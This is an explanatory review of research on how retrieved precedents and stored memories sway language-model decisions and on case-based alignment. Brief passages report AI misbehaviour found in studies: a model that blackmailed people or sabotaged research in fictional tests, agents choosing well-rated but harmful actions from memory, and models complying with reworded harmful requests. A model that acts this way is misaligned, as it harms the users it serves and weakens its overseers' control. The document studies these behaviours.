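In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much similar past cases affect a model's decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies on topics such as refunds, warranties, travel insurance and tax penalties, then wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, approved in some tries and denied in others. They prompted the model to apply the written criteria to the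 facts, so the past cases had no official authority.

### The hot-water refund

In one refund request, a guest rents an apartment through Airbnb for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. She reports it on the first day and sends a video. The host answers that the tank is small and refills in an hour, and she stays. The paraphrased policy covers an advertised amenity that does not work but excludes minor inconveniences, so either approving or denying the refund is defensible. With no past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six tries.

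Yao and colleagues then added three past cases, all near-copies of the request with a few details changed. In one set, the facts called for denial:

- The shower head sprayed slightly to one side.
- The hot water ran out because the guests had left the tap running for an hour.
- The guest complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence.

In the other set, the facts called for approval:

- The host cancelled the day before the stay.
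- There was no hot water at all in winter, and the guest left on the second day.
- There was no running water at all, and the guest left the same day.

The researchers could also change the decision recorded under each past case, or leave it out:

| Facts of the past cases | Recorded decisions | Refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | none | 3 of 6 |
| Call for denial | deny | 0 of 6 |
| Call for denial | approve | 6 of 6 |
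| Call for denial | hidden | 6 of 6 |
| Call for approval | hidden | 0 of 6 |

Changing one word under each of three past cases moved the outcome from certain refusal of a refund to certain approval. More oddly, when the past decisions were hidden, DeepSeek approved the refund if the past guests had weak claims and refused it if they had strong ones. After reading about stays with no hot water or no water at all, it justified its refusal by calling this guest's problem "a minor inconvenience".

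### The effect of the recorded decisions

Six tries at one request prove little, but the 65 requests together showed the same pattern. These are DeepSeek's approval rates, which compare with 51.5% when it saw no past cases:

| Recorded decisions | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Hidden | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Switching the labels from deny to approve raised approvals by 33.6 percentage points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies.

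Telling the model to disregard the labels only partly reduced their effect. When the prompt warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria should decide, the label effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8. An outright instruction not to rely on past decisions did no better, leaving an effect of 29.1 points. In a separate test with invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

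Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small, a medium and a large model from each of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. The table gives changes in approval in percentage points. The label columns show the effect of switching the labels from deny to approve, and the facts columns show the effect of replacing weak past claims with strong ones while hiding the decisions.

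| Model | Labels, first set | Labels, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
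| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The researchers detected no positive label effect in Opus, Terra or Sol, and on the second set Sol's decisions moved away from the labels. Labels can influence individual decisions even when the average effect is near zero, because opposite shifts can cancel out. On the second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

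Following the labels can be useful. Three people who had not seen the labels used the written policies to judge 40 of the requests and agreed on an answer for 39. Compared with having no past cases, DeepSeek matched their answer 20.5 percentage points more often when the labels agreed with it and 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted it. Methods that guide a model with a community's past decisions, such as case law grounding, depend on the model's tendency to follow those decisions.

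### Why hiding the outcomes does not make retrieval neutral

If an engineer who distrusts the recorded decisions deletes them and shows the model only the facts, the past cases can still affect its approvals. In all six Claude and GPT models, strong past claims led to fewer approvals than weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. Strong claims from the second set also reduced approvals in all six models compared with a search that returned nothing.

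Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the strong claims to identify what the new request lacks, such as a guest who had to move out. Or the strong claims may raise the standard it applies, as a good candidate can make the next one look worse. DeepSeek's shift was about the same size whether the human judges favoured approval or denial, but this doesn't help to decide between the explanations. People also rate things relative to the range they have just seen, according to research cited in *Judged in Company* (2026), a study of how a language model's verdict on one item depends on the others in the same batch.

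On either explanation, the choice of similarity measure can affect the result even when there are no decisions to copy. Suppose a refund desk hides the outcomes of all past cases, and a guest complains that she had only ten minutes of hot water. A measure that compares what broke will return other water failures, some of them total, and her complaint will look minor. A measure that compares how badly the problem spoiled the stay might instead return a dripping tap and a slow internet connection, which would make her claim seem stronger. Deciding which comparison is fair to her is a value judgment, though the person who chose the search method may have thought only about finding relevant documents.

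Past cases may hurt the strongest models more than they help. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the human judges' answer 94.9% of the time without past cases, and less often with every set of unlabelled cases. Even when a search supplied cases with the intended labels, agreement with the judges fell by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus.

### Less similar cases and automatic search

Yao and colleagues tested whether the past cases had to be so similar by giving DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The facts still mattered, with strong and weak claims differing by 16.7 points, compared with 30.3 for near-copies of the request itself. DeepSeek gave a recorded decision much more weight when the case closely resembled the new one. A similarity measure that favours such cases also selects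 the labels most likely to sway the model.

Earlier decisions can somewhat influence a model's later ones even when the cases aren't closely alike. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items. Temkit reports that the earlier verdicts shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items the model was already unsure about, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty.

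In their last experiment, Yao and colleagues used a keyword search to pick the three past cases from a store of 780. For 61 of the 65 requests, the search returned only near-copies of the request. Switching all the retrieved labels from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approvals by 71.0 points. After they removed each request's near-copies from the store, the effect was still 25.1 points, presumably because the search found closer matches than the random assignment had.

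They also reversed every label in the store, as if the organisation had recorded all its decisions wrongly. DeepSeek's approvals moved towards the wrong labels by 24.9 points, or by 15.6 points when the store had no near-copies of the request. The researchers detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

These numbers come from requests chosen because DeepSeek's answers to them varied, and decisions on clear-cut requests would probably shift less. However, the label effect was still 41.5 points on the 41 of 65 requests that a retest found to be less evenly balanced than they had first seemed. A larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the past cases themselves, whereas a real company's files would contain fewer near-copies and messier facts.

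### Agents that learn from their own past tasks

Many agents, such as Memento, add their own completed tasks to memory and consult them later, unlike the model in the refund experiment, whose decisions were not added to the store. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, describes similarity search as the dominant way to retrieve such memories and notes that it assumes a relevant memory is one with a similar meaning.

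In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents over long runs of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each had its own similarity measure. The medical agent compared the embeddings of questions, while the driving agent compared features such as the car's current state and goal.

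In all three, the more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Any competent agent would show some of it, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Better evidence comes from a test in which they added random errors to the driving agent's starting memory. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

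They then compared four policies for what to store. All four started from the same memory of 100 or 180 cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents got right:

| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
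| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new, although the difference for network attacks was only three tasks out of 1,200. It stored its mistakes along with its successes, then retrieved the mistakes for similar tasks and repeated them, which the researchers call error propagation. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with further tests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The results for Opus and Sol suggest that newer models may copy less.

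Some stored cases scored as similar to many new tasks but never helped with them. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting cases that had a poor record after several uses, which partly makes up for a similarity measure that picks the wrong ones. Deleting them raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when results were judged against the known right answers. But accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model judged the results, because its mistakes led the agent to delete useful cases.

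Similarity also helps agents. *MemRL* (2026) reports that its memory system improved performance most where tasks were most alike, with a gain of 17.2 points on a set of repetitive household tasks. But searching by surface resemblance can miss useful cases. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), descriptions of new tasks shared less than 3% of their words with the records of relevant past ones. *Hippo* (2026) therefore uses embeddings only to make a shortlist, then has the agent choose the past cases whose guidance applies to its task.

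Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from cases that went well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave seven leading models of the time records of past actions and their ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. A medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models chose actions that earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memory. As with similar instructions, telling the models to treat the memories as "for reference only" helped only partly, lowering the figure to 51.4%.

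The researchers wrote those 40 cases to bring out the problem, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens in practice. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it was much less safe, apparently because it had learned from that single stored case that refunds earn good ratings.

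### Errors that return through stored rules

Many agents also write general rules from their experience, such as "refund guests who send a video". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a bad rule can last. In propagation, the agent retrieves the rule for a later task and applies it again. In reproduction, the agent acts on the rule and stores a record of what it did. It later writes a new rule from that record with the same mistake, so deleting the first rule doesn't remove the second.

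Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep the records but write fresh guidance for each task and throw it away afterwards. They compared this with a version that saved the guidance for later use, on simulated household tasks and online shopping:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
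| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the guidance lowered success in all four comparisons, but this doesn't show which of the two processes was responsible. For reproduction, the main evidence is a count of rules linked to poor results. In most of six settings, a new rule was more likely to be linked to poor results if the agent had been using another such rule when it produced the records the new one was based on. Difficult tasks could explain this even if no rule inherited flaws from an earlier one, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

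They also tested the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with wrong ones. Saved rules can be useful when someone has checked them.

Writing a rule involves a similarity judgment too, because the agent has to decide which past tasks belong together. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that agents often merged puzzles of different types when forced to summarise them after every batch. GPT-5.4 had solved all of one set of 19 puzzles without memory, but it solved only 52.6% of them after ten rounds of rewriting its notes on those same puzzles with the correct solutions supplied. Retrieval did not cause the drop,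 because the model saw all its notes at once. Notes written separately for each type of task stayed more useful than notes written from a mixture.

A correct rule can also cause failures if the agent applies it to a case that differs in a relevant way. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge attributed 52% of them to something the agent had followed from memory. The stored item was wrong in 70 cases, and in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task. Lee and colleagues then let the agent look up the original record behind each lesson, so it could check whether the two situations were alike. Failures on previously solved tasks fell from 6.5% to 4.5%.

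### How a poor similarity measure could feed itself

These findings suggest how a bad choice of measure could become harder to correct over time. Suppose a refund desk uses a nearest-neighbour classifier in which every case tied for closest gets a vote. It compares complaints by whether they are short or long, with a weight of 2, and by whether the guest sent a video, with a weight of 1. Nobody meant to penalise people who write little, many of whom may be writing in a foreign language. The desk starts with three short complaints without videos, which staff denied, and three long complaints with videos, which staff approved.

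1. A guest sends a short complaint with a video. It is at distance 1 from the denied cases and distance 2 from the approved ones, so the program denies it.
2. The program stores the denial as a new case.
3. The next guest who sends a short complaint with a video matches that case exactly, and the program denies her too.
4. After ten such guests, the files contain ten denials of people who sent a video.
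5. An engineer notices the problem and removes length from the measure. The next guest with a video is now equally close to ten denied cases and three approved ones, so the program still denies her.

Using the original six cases, the corrected measure would have approved all ten guests. Correcting the measure later isn't enough, because the files still contain decisions made with the old one.

Testing the two measures on the stored cases would make the problem worse by favoring the old one. If the engineer hides each of the 16 decisions in turn and predicts it from the others, the old measure gets all 16 right and the corrected one gets 13. The old measure looks more accurate because it produced most of the decisions it is predicting.

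*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns of a similar loop, in which agents may store highly rated actions, retrieve them by similarity and gradually turn them into general habits. But the example above is an inference from separate findings. Yao and colleagues varied the labels, the facts and the closeness of the past cases, Xiong and colleagues varied what the agent stored, and Wang and colleagues varied whether it kept its rules. None of them ran the same system with two similarity measures that reflected different values and compared who gained and who lost.

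A language model might also weaken the loop. Opus and Sol did not reliably follow the labels on similar cases, so a file full of wrongful denials might not make them deny more requests. But the facts of those cases could strengthen the loop. If the desk keeps denying people with good claims, and the model is given those claims without the decisions, the next request may look weaker by comparison. If the model is also given the decisions, the result will depend on the model.

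The most effective remedy in Xiong and colleagues' experiments was to store only results that matched a known right answer. A program can check whether a car's planned path was close to the correct one. Close calls at a refund desk have no known right answer, and reasonable people could disagree about the hot-water case. Someone would have to review the decisions before they became precedents, and a reviewer who also thought that short complaints deserved less trust would approve the same denials.

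## Can AI systems be aligned with a collection of decided cases?

Some researchers propose building a collection of cases, having people judge each one, and using the judgments to guide an AI system's conduct. Unlike a refund desk's files, which record whatever its staff and programs happened to decide, this collection is built on purpose. The approach, called case-based alignment, is partly a response to the more common practice of giving a model written principles. People who disagree about what fairness means may still agree on what a chatbot should tell a particular person. But the system has to work out which judged cases a new request resembles.

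### Building a repository of cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe a way to build such a collection and give examples from legal advice:

1. Collect seed cases. They gathered 33 questions that someone might put to a chatbot, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit, a website made up of discussion groups.
2. Ask experts what matters. Twenty legal experts from the US and UK met online in six small groups. They discussed which kinds of response suited each question and which "key dimensions" of the case affected their view.
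3. Generate variations. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rewrites a seed case several times, changing the details along one dimension.
4. Ask the public. Paid online workers rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and they can edit cases that are unclear or make no sense.

The experts and the public choose among five kinds of response. The chatbot can warn that the question breaks its rules, refuse and recommend a professional, answer in general terms, answer with specific facts, or ask a follow-up question.

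One seed case comes from the owner of a mobile game company who sells players' data and wants a legal strategy. The experts' dimensions for this case included where the company operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, and whether any players are minors. GPT-4 wrote three versions for the advertiser dimension. The advertisers collect no data in the first, collect data but keep it to themselves in the second, and share the data they collect with the company in the third. If the public accepted a specific answer to the first two versions but not to the third, the repository would show that sharing data matters.

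Feng and colleagues intend the repository to work alongside written principles. Because it is separate from any model's training, developers of different models could use the same one. The paper shows how to build a repository but does not test whether a model behaves better with it.

### How the list of dimensions fixes likeness in advance

The public can compare only the differences that appear in the cases. None of the dimensions listed for the game company concerns whether the person asking can afford a lawyer. If no version mentions this, the ratings cannot show whether people want a chatbot to give fuller answers to those who cannot get help elsewhere. The ratings would then provide no basis for a model guided by them to treat ability to pay as relevant.

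The number of versions matters too. Suppose GPT-4 writes versions in which the youngest players are 10, 15 and 30. If people accept a certain answer only when the youngest players are 30, the dividing line could lie anywhere between 15 and 30, and the cases would not determine how a model should treat players of 18.

Online workers can partly correct this by changing the dimension or rewriting the text in the editing tool. But a worker sees one case at a time, so she would have to notice a missing consideration on her own.

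The experts also have more authority on some dimensions than on others. Lawyers know better than most people which states have privacy laws. But deciding how cautious a chatbot should be with someone who cannot pay for advice is a value judgment, and a law degree gives no special authority to make it. The workshops listed both kinds of consideration together.

### Case law grounding

Even a good repository needs a method for finding the cases that bear on a new request. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier with an added selection step. A program first retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's by cosine similarity. A person or a language model then marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable. The new case gets the most common outcome among the precedents.

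Chen and Zhang tried it with five groups. Three were Reddit forums, where the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two were people who had seen toxic posts online, split by whether they had also been targets of such posts. The task there was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5 as each group would. The study included 35 Reddit users and 60 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants.

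Some participants worked from past cases and others from written rules, such as a forum's published guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did the same tasks both ways. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the forum's moderators had done or the group's average rating. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers were with past cases than with rules:

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
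|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole forum | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant in the first four rows but not in the last. AmItheAsshole is a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may help less there because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, but they had too little data to test this.

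People's gains in the first four groups also depended on the precedents being binding. After marking the cases, each participant gave her own verdict, which did not have to follow those cases. In those four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. The pattern reversed on AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison for GPT-4 Turbo because the precedents would not all fit into one prompt.

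One possible explanation is that participants had their own ideas about which comments were acceptable but were scored on whether they matched the moderators' decisions. This scoring is useful if the aim is to reproduce a community's decisions. However, both the precedents and the correct answers for the forums came from past moderation, so if moderators had often removed harmless comments written in dialect, doing the same would have raised the accuracy score. The experiment is good evidence that a group's past decisions can predict its other decisions better than its written rules do, though it does not test whether those decisions were fair.

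### What choosing precedents can and cannot repair

A reader who selects among the retrieved cases can discard those that the embedding wrongly ranks as close, but she can't recover relevant cases that were never retrieved. Suppose a new comment quotes an insult in order to complain about it. Retrieval may return comments that used the same insult as an attack, which moderators removed. The reader can mark those as inapplicable and rely instead on a comment that quoted an insult to report it. But if retrieval returns only the fifteen closest comments and that one ranks sixteenth, she won't see it.

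Chen and Zhang estimated this limit by calculating the accuracy of a perfect selector, one that always picks a case with the right outcome if retrieval has returned any. When few cases were retrieved, even a perfect selector made mistakes, because sometimes none of the cases had the right outcome. These mistakes mostly disappeared when more cases were retrieved.

This is less reassuring than it sounds for keep-or-remove decisions, because fifteen comments will often include at least one that moderators kept and one that they removed. The perfect selector then gets full credit whatever the right answer is, even if the comment with the matching outcome is unrelated to the new one.

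The embedding also affects the decision after the cases are retrieved. If the precedents the reader marks are tied, the program follows the closest one. If she marks none, it follows the closest retrieved case, even though she has just judged that it does not apply. Suppose moderators removed the closest comment and kept the other 14, and the reader finds all 15 irrelevant. The program then removes the new comment. Sending it to a moderator would be slower but would respect the reader's judgment that the files contain no precedent.

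The choice of precedents can also depend on how they were decided, as well as on their similarity. GPT-4 Turbo's prompt included the past decision, and Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions sway some models. A person who already wants to keep a comment could likewise select only comments that moderators kept. To save labour, Chen and Zhang left out the written argument that a lawyer would give for each precedent, so anyone reviewing the decision can see which cases counted but not which similarities made them count.

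Correct precedents can also mislead. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that acted as guards, deciding which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing an item that resembled a restricted one, a guard was more likely to wrongly release a restricted item. Stating each item's status removed the effect in most of the affected models. A model choosing among precedents may therefore need information about the property that separates two similar cases, which a repository can supply only if that property was recorded.

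### Caputo's critique

In his essay on alignment and legal theory, Caputo discusses case repositories at length and criticizes how they handle similarity. He has since begun working with the researchers who proposed them.

He objects that the expert workshops undermine pluralism, the room that Sunstein's account of analogy leaves for people with different values. If experts choose the dimensions, groups with no members among the experts have no say in which differences the public gets to consider. The editing tool only partly answers this objection, because the experts still set the starting list.

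Caputo also argues that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the judged cases to new ones. Suppose people want an online game to limit spending by a 12-year-old but not by a 30-year-old. A model might infer that what matters is age, dependence on parents, or the legal capacity to sign a contract. All three fit both cases, but they could lead to different answers for an adult whose money a guardian controls. Adding that case to the repository would help, but Caputo considers it infeasible to collect enough cases to cover almost every possibility.

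Finally, he argues that dimensions of similarity should be open to democratic deliberation if they are going to govern people. When the US Congress dislikes how a court has extended its earlier decisions, it can often pass a law to overturn the result. People affected by how a chatbot interprets its precedents have no comparable power. This objection would apply even if the experts had chosen the dimensions well, because it concerns whether they had the authority to choose them.

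### Letting a language model generate the variations

Caputo proposes dropping the expert workshops and starting with principles chosen by the public. A partial model for this is a project in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and reduced the results to 75. In Caputo's version, a language model would take a principle such as fairness and write many applications of it, including borderline ones. People would say whether each application represents fairness and could explain why.

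Cases that involve several principles would go to people who had chosen different principles. If someone who cares most about fairness and someone who cares most about liberty gave the same answer, the model could rely on that answer without settling which principle matters more.

This gives the public more influence over what a principle means. But without the experts, the language model largely determines which features vary from case to case. If asked for 20 applications of fairness, it might produce cases about wages, exam marks and hospital queues that vary effort and need but never caste or immigration status. The public could then discuss all 20 without discovering that the model had supplied much of the similarity measure. If the features came from a workshop instead, critics could at least find out who attended.

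Caputo himself calls language models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to reproduce whatever view is most common in their training data, which would make the problem worse. A minority whose concerns seldom appear in that data could be missing from the generated cases, much as it could be missing from a panel of lawyers. Public ratings could filter out bad cases but would not reveal this gap, because people cannot rate a case that the model never wrote.

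The written explanations partly remedy this, since participants can mention a consideration that did not vary across the cases. Organisers could also let participants write cases and publish a list of every dimension that varied across the cases, noting who or what proposed each one. Experts could then add facts that the public might not know, such as which states have privacy laws, without deciding alone what matters. None of these measures would make a model's extrapolation fully predictable.

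### Cases compared with written principles

Principles have advantages over a repository of decided cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. A critic can read it and object to a passage without going through thousands of cases. A principle can also apply to situations that nobody has judged.

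Its main weakness is vagueness. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model was better at detecting harmful responses than one trained on human ratings. But the researchers warned that a model will interpret such a phrase using its training data, in ways that are hard to foresee. They also found that more specific principles gave them better control over particular kinds of behaviour.

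Developers can reduce vagueness without using cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes revising ambiguous rules until interpreters disagree less about them. It also proposes giving models instructions for interpreting rules, similar to the conventions courts follow when reading statutes.

Cases make a principle's meaning more concrete, but they don't automatically have public authority. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes both case repositories and case law grounding, argues that law's main advantage as a guide for AI is its public legitimacy. A court's decision gets some of that legitimacy from published procedures and the possibility of appeal. A moderator's decision to delete a comment may have neither, even if a program later treats it as a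 precedent.

### Experiments from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether examples or principles guide models better, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional test scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, misconduct fell to about 3%.

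Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. These conversations were far less like the test, since the AI itself was not tempted to do wrong. Before training, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the examples therefore mattered more than how closely they resembled the test. The researchers conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

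Their examples were training material, not precedents for a model to look up, so the result is not direct evidence against case law grounding. But it is a reason to store explanations alongside verdicts in a repository. The workers in Feng and colleagues' process rate responses from 1 to 5, so a model has to infer why one response was better than another.

The evidence in favour of cases comes from Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They compared detailed safety rules with a short set of rules accompanied by illustrative cases, using small open models. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful requests after an automated attack had reworded them:

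| Guidance | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Short rules and cases in the prompt | 72.2% | 48.4% |
| Training on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| Training on reasoning from short rules and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |
| Full method, with rewards for reasoned refusals | 20.4% | 76.2% |

Short rules with cases did better than detailed rules in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Llama did much worse with either kind of guidance in its prompt than with none. The full method also made both models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

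The version with cases also has much shorter rules. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules lead small models to focus on the listed hazards and overlook others. Without a test of the short rules alone, we can't tell how much the cases contributed.

For the full method, Jin and colleagues also trained only on requests that the model should refuse. Their introductory example is a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that she hosts herself, which a rule against writing cyberattacks would forbid. A collection meant to teach a model the difference between this teacher and a criminal would also need requests that the model should grant.

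Similarity in this method depends on a list of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and elections. During training, a request's category determines which cases accompany it. One training request asks where to hide a camera to spy on a roommate, which falls under privacy. Suppose another person wants to hide a camera in her own flat because a former partner keeps breaking in. The list has no category for people trying to protect themselves. A classifier could put her request under privacy too and match it with cases about spying, although her concern for her safety makes her situation different.

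Cases can also help people write better rules, so that no program has to match new requests to old ones. *PolicyCraft* (2024) presents a system for groups to draft policies by discussing concrete cases. Students in two university classes used it to decide which uses of generative AI their courses should allow. A student who wants an AI tool to check her grammar can then look for that use in the policy and, if the wording is unclear, ask the class to discuss her case.

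## How can one find out and test what a similarity measure treats as important?

Anyone who wants to criticise a similarity measure must first find out what affects its results, and the formula may not show this. A bank might give bankruptcy five times the weight of income, but if hardly anyone on file has been bankrupt, income will still determine most applicants' neighbours. An embedding has no such weights to read. An auditor can instead run the measure on cases and examine the results, and there are four main ways to do this.

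### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test is to copy a case, change one feature of the copy, and look up the nearest neighbours of both versions. The auditor counts how many neighbours differ, checks whether the outcome differs, and repeats this for many cases. Suppose a bank uses five neighbours. If changing only an applicant's postcode replaces three of them on average, and changing only her income by £2,000 replaces one, the postcode matters more than £2,000 of income, even if the designers did not intend it to.

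The same test works on texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most of the models did about as well as a random ordering, or worse. In another experiment, researchers used sentences with controlled structures and found that similarity scores depended more on shared nouns for the participants than on a shared verb. A case about a landlord who threatened a tenant could therefore be scored as similar to one about a landlord who overcharged a tenant.

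This test can only find features that the auditor thinks to change. It can also miss a feature that affects the measure through other features, as race may through postcode and taste in music. Changing all of these together would reveal the effect, but she could not tell which change mattered.

When a language model makes the final decision, changing the neighbours doesn't always change the outcome. The auditor therefore also has to vary the past cases' facts separately from their recorded decisions, as in the refund experiment.

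### Asking people and the measure the same question

An auditor can also pick three cases, ask people whether A is closer to B or to C, and check whether the measure agrees. A common variant asks people to pick the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains how to get a model's answer from its similarity scores, by finding the closest pair among three images and treating the remaining image as the odd one out. The model's score is the share of triplets on which it chose the same image as the person, and guessing would score 33%.

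Carefully chosen triplets of cases can show which features a measure weights most. Suppose an auditor collects 200 triplets of loan applicants in which A matches B on income and C on payment history. If the bank's measure places B closer to A in 180 of them, and loan officers choose C in 150, the measure gives income more weight relative to payment history than the officers do.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) note in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that n cases produce n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplet questions, or 485,100 for 100 cases. That is too many to ask, so the result depends on which triplets the auditor samples. The auditor also needs to compare the result with how often people agree with each other. If two loan officers give the same answer only 65% of the time, a measure that matches each of them 62% of the time does about as well as a colleague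 would.

An auditor can use triplets to learn that people and the measure disagree about three X-rays, but not what in the images caused the disagreement. The study of invented rules for meals and pets also found that wording affects people's answers, so they may not always answer the question she had in mind.

### Swapping in other defensible measures

A third method is to rerun past decisions with other defensible measures and count how many decisions change. Suppose a bank does this for 1,000 loan decisions. One alternative measure scales the features differently, another doubles the weight of payment history, and a third adds up the differences instead of their squares. Suppose 120 decisions would change under at least one of the three, and 90 of those involve people from a group of 300 who recently moved to the country.

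| | People | Decisions that change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Recent arrivals | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 30 | about 4% |

The overall figure of 12% does not show that a recent arrival's result is about seven times as likely as other people's to depend on which defensible measure the bank picked. If the changes had nothing to do with being a recent arrival, we would expect about 36 of the 120 to affect recent arrivals, and chance would almost never produce 90.

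The 90 may include both refusals that would become approvals and approvals that would become refusals, so the rates don't show that the bank treats recent arrivals worse. The auditor should count the two kinds of change separately. The rates also don't show which measure is right.

These results also don't show why recent arrivals are affected more. They may have few close matches on file, so that almost any small change would give them new neighbours. The auditor could test this by keeping the original measure, removing a random 5% of the past cases and rerunning the decisions. If nearly as many recent arrivals get a different result as when the measure was changed, the shortage of close matches explains much of the gap. Collecting more cases, or sending these applications to a loan officer, might then help more than changing the weights.

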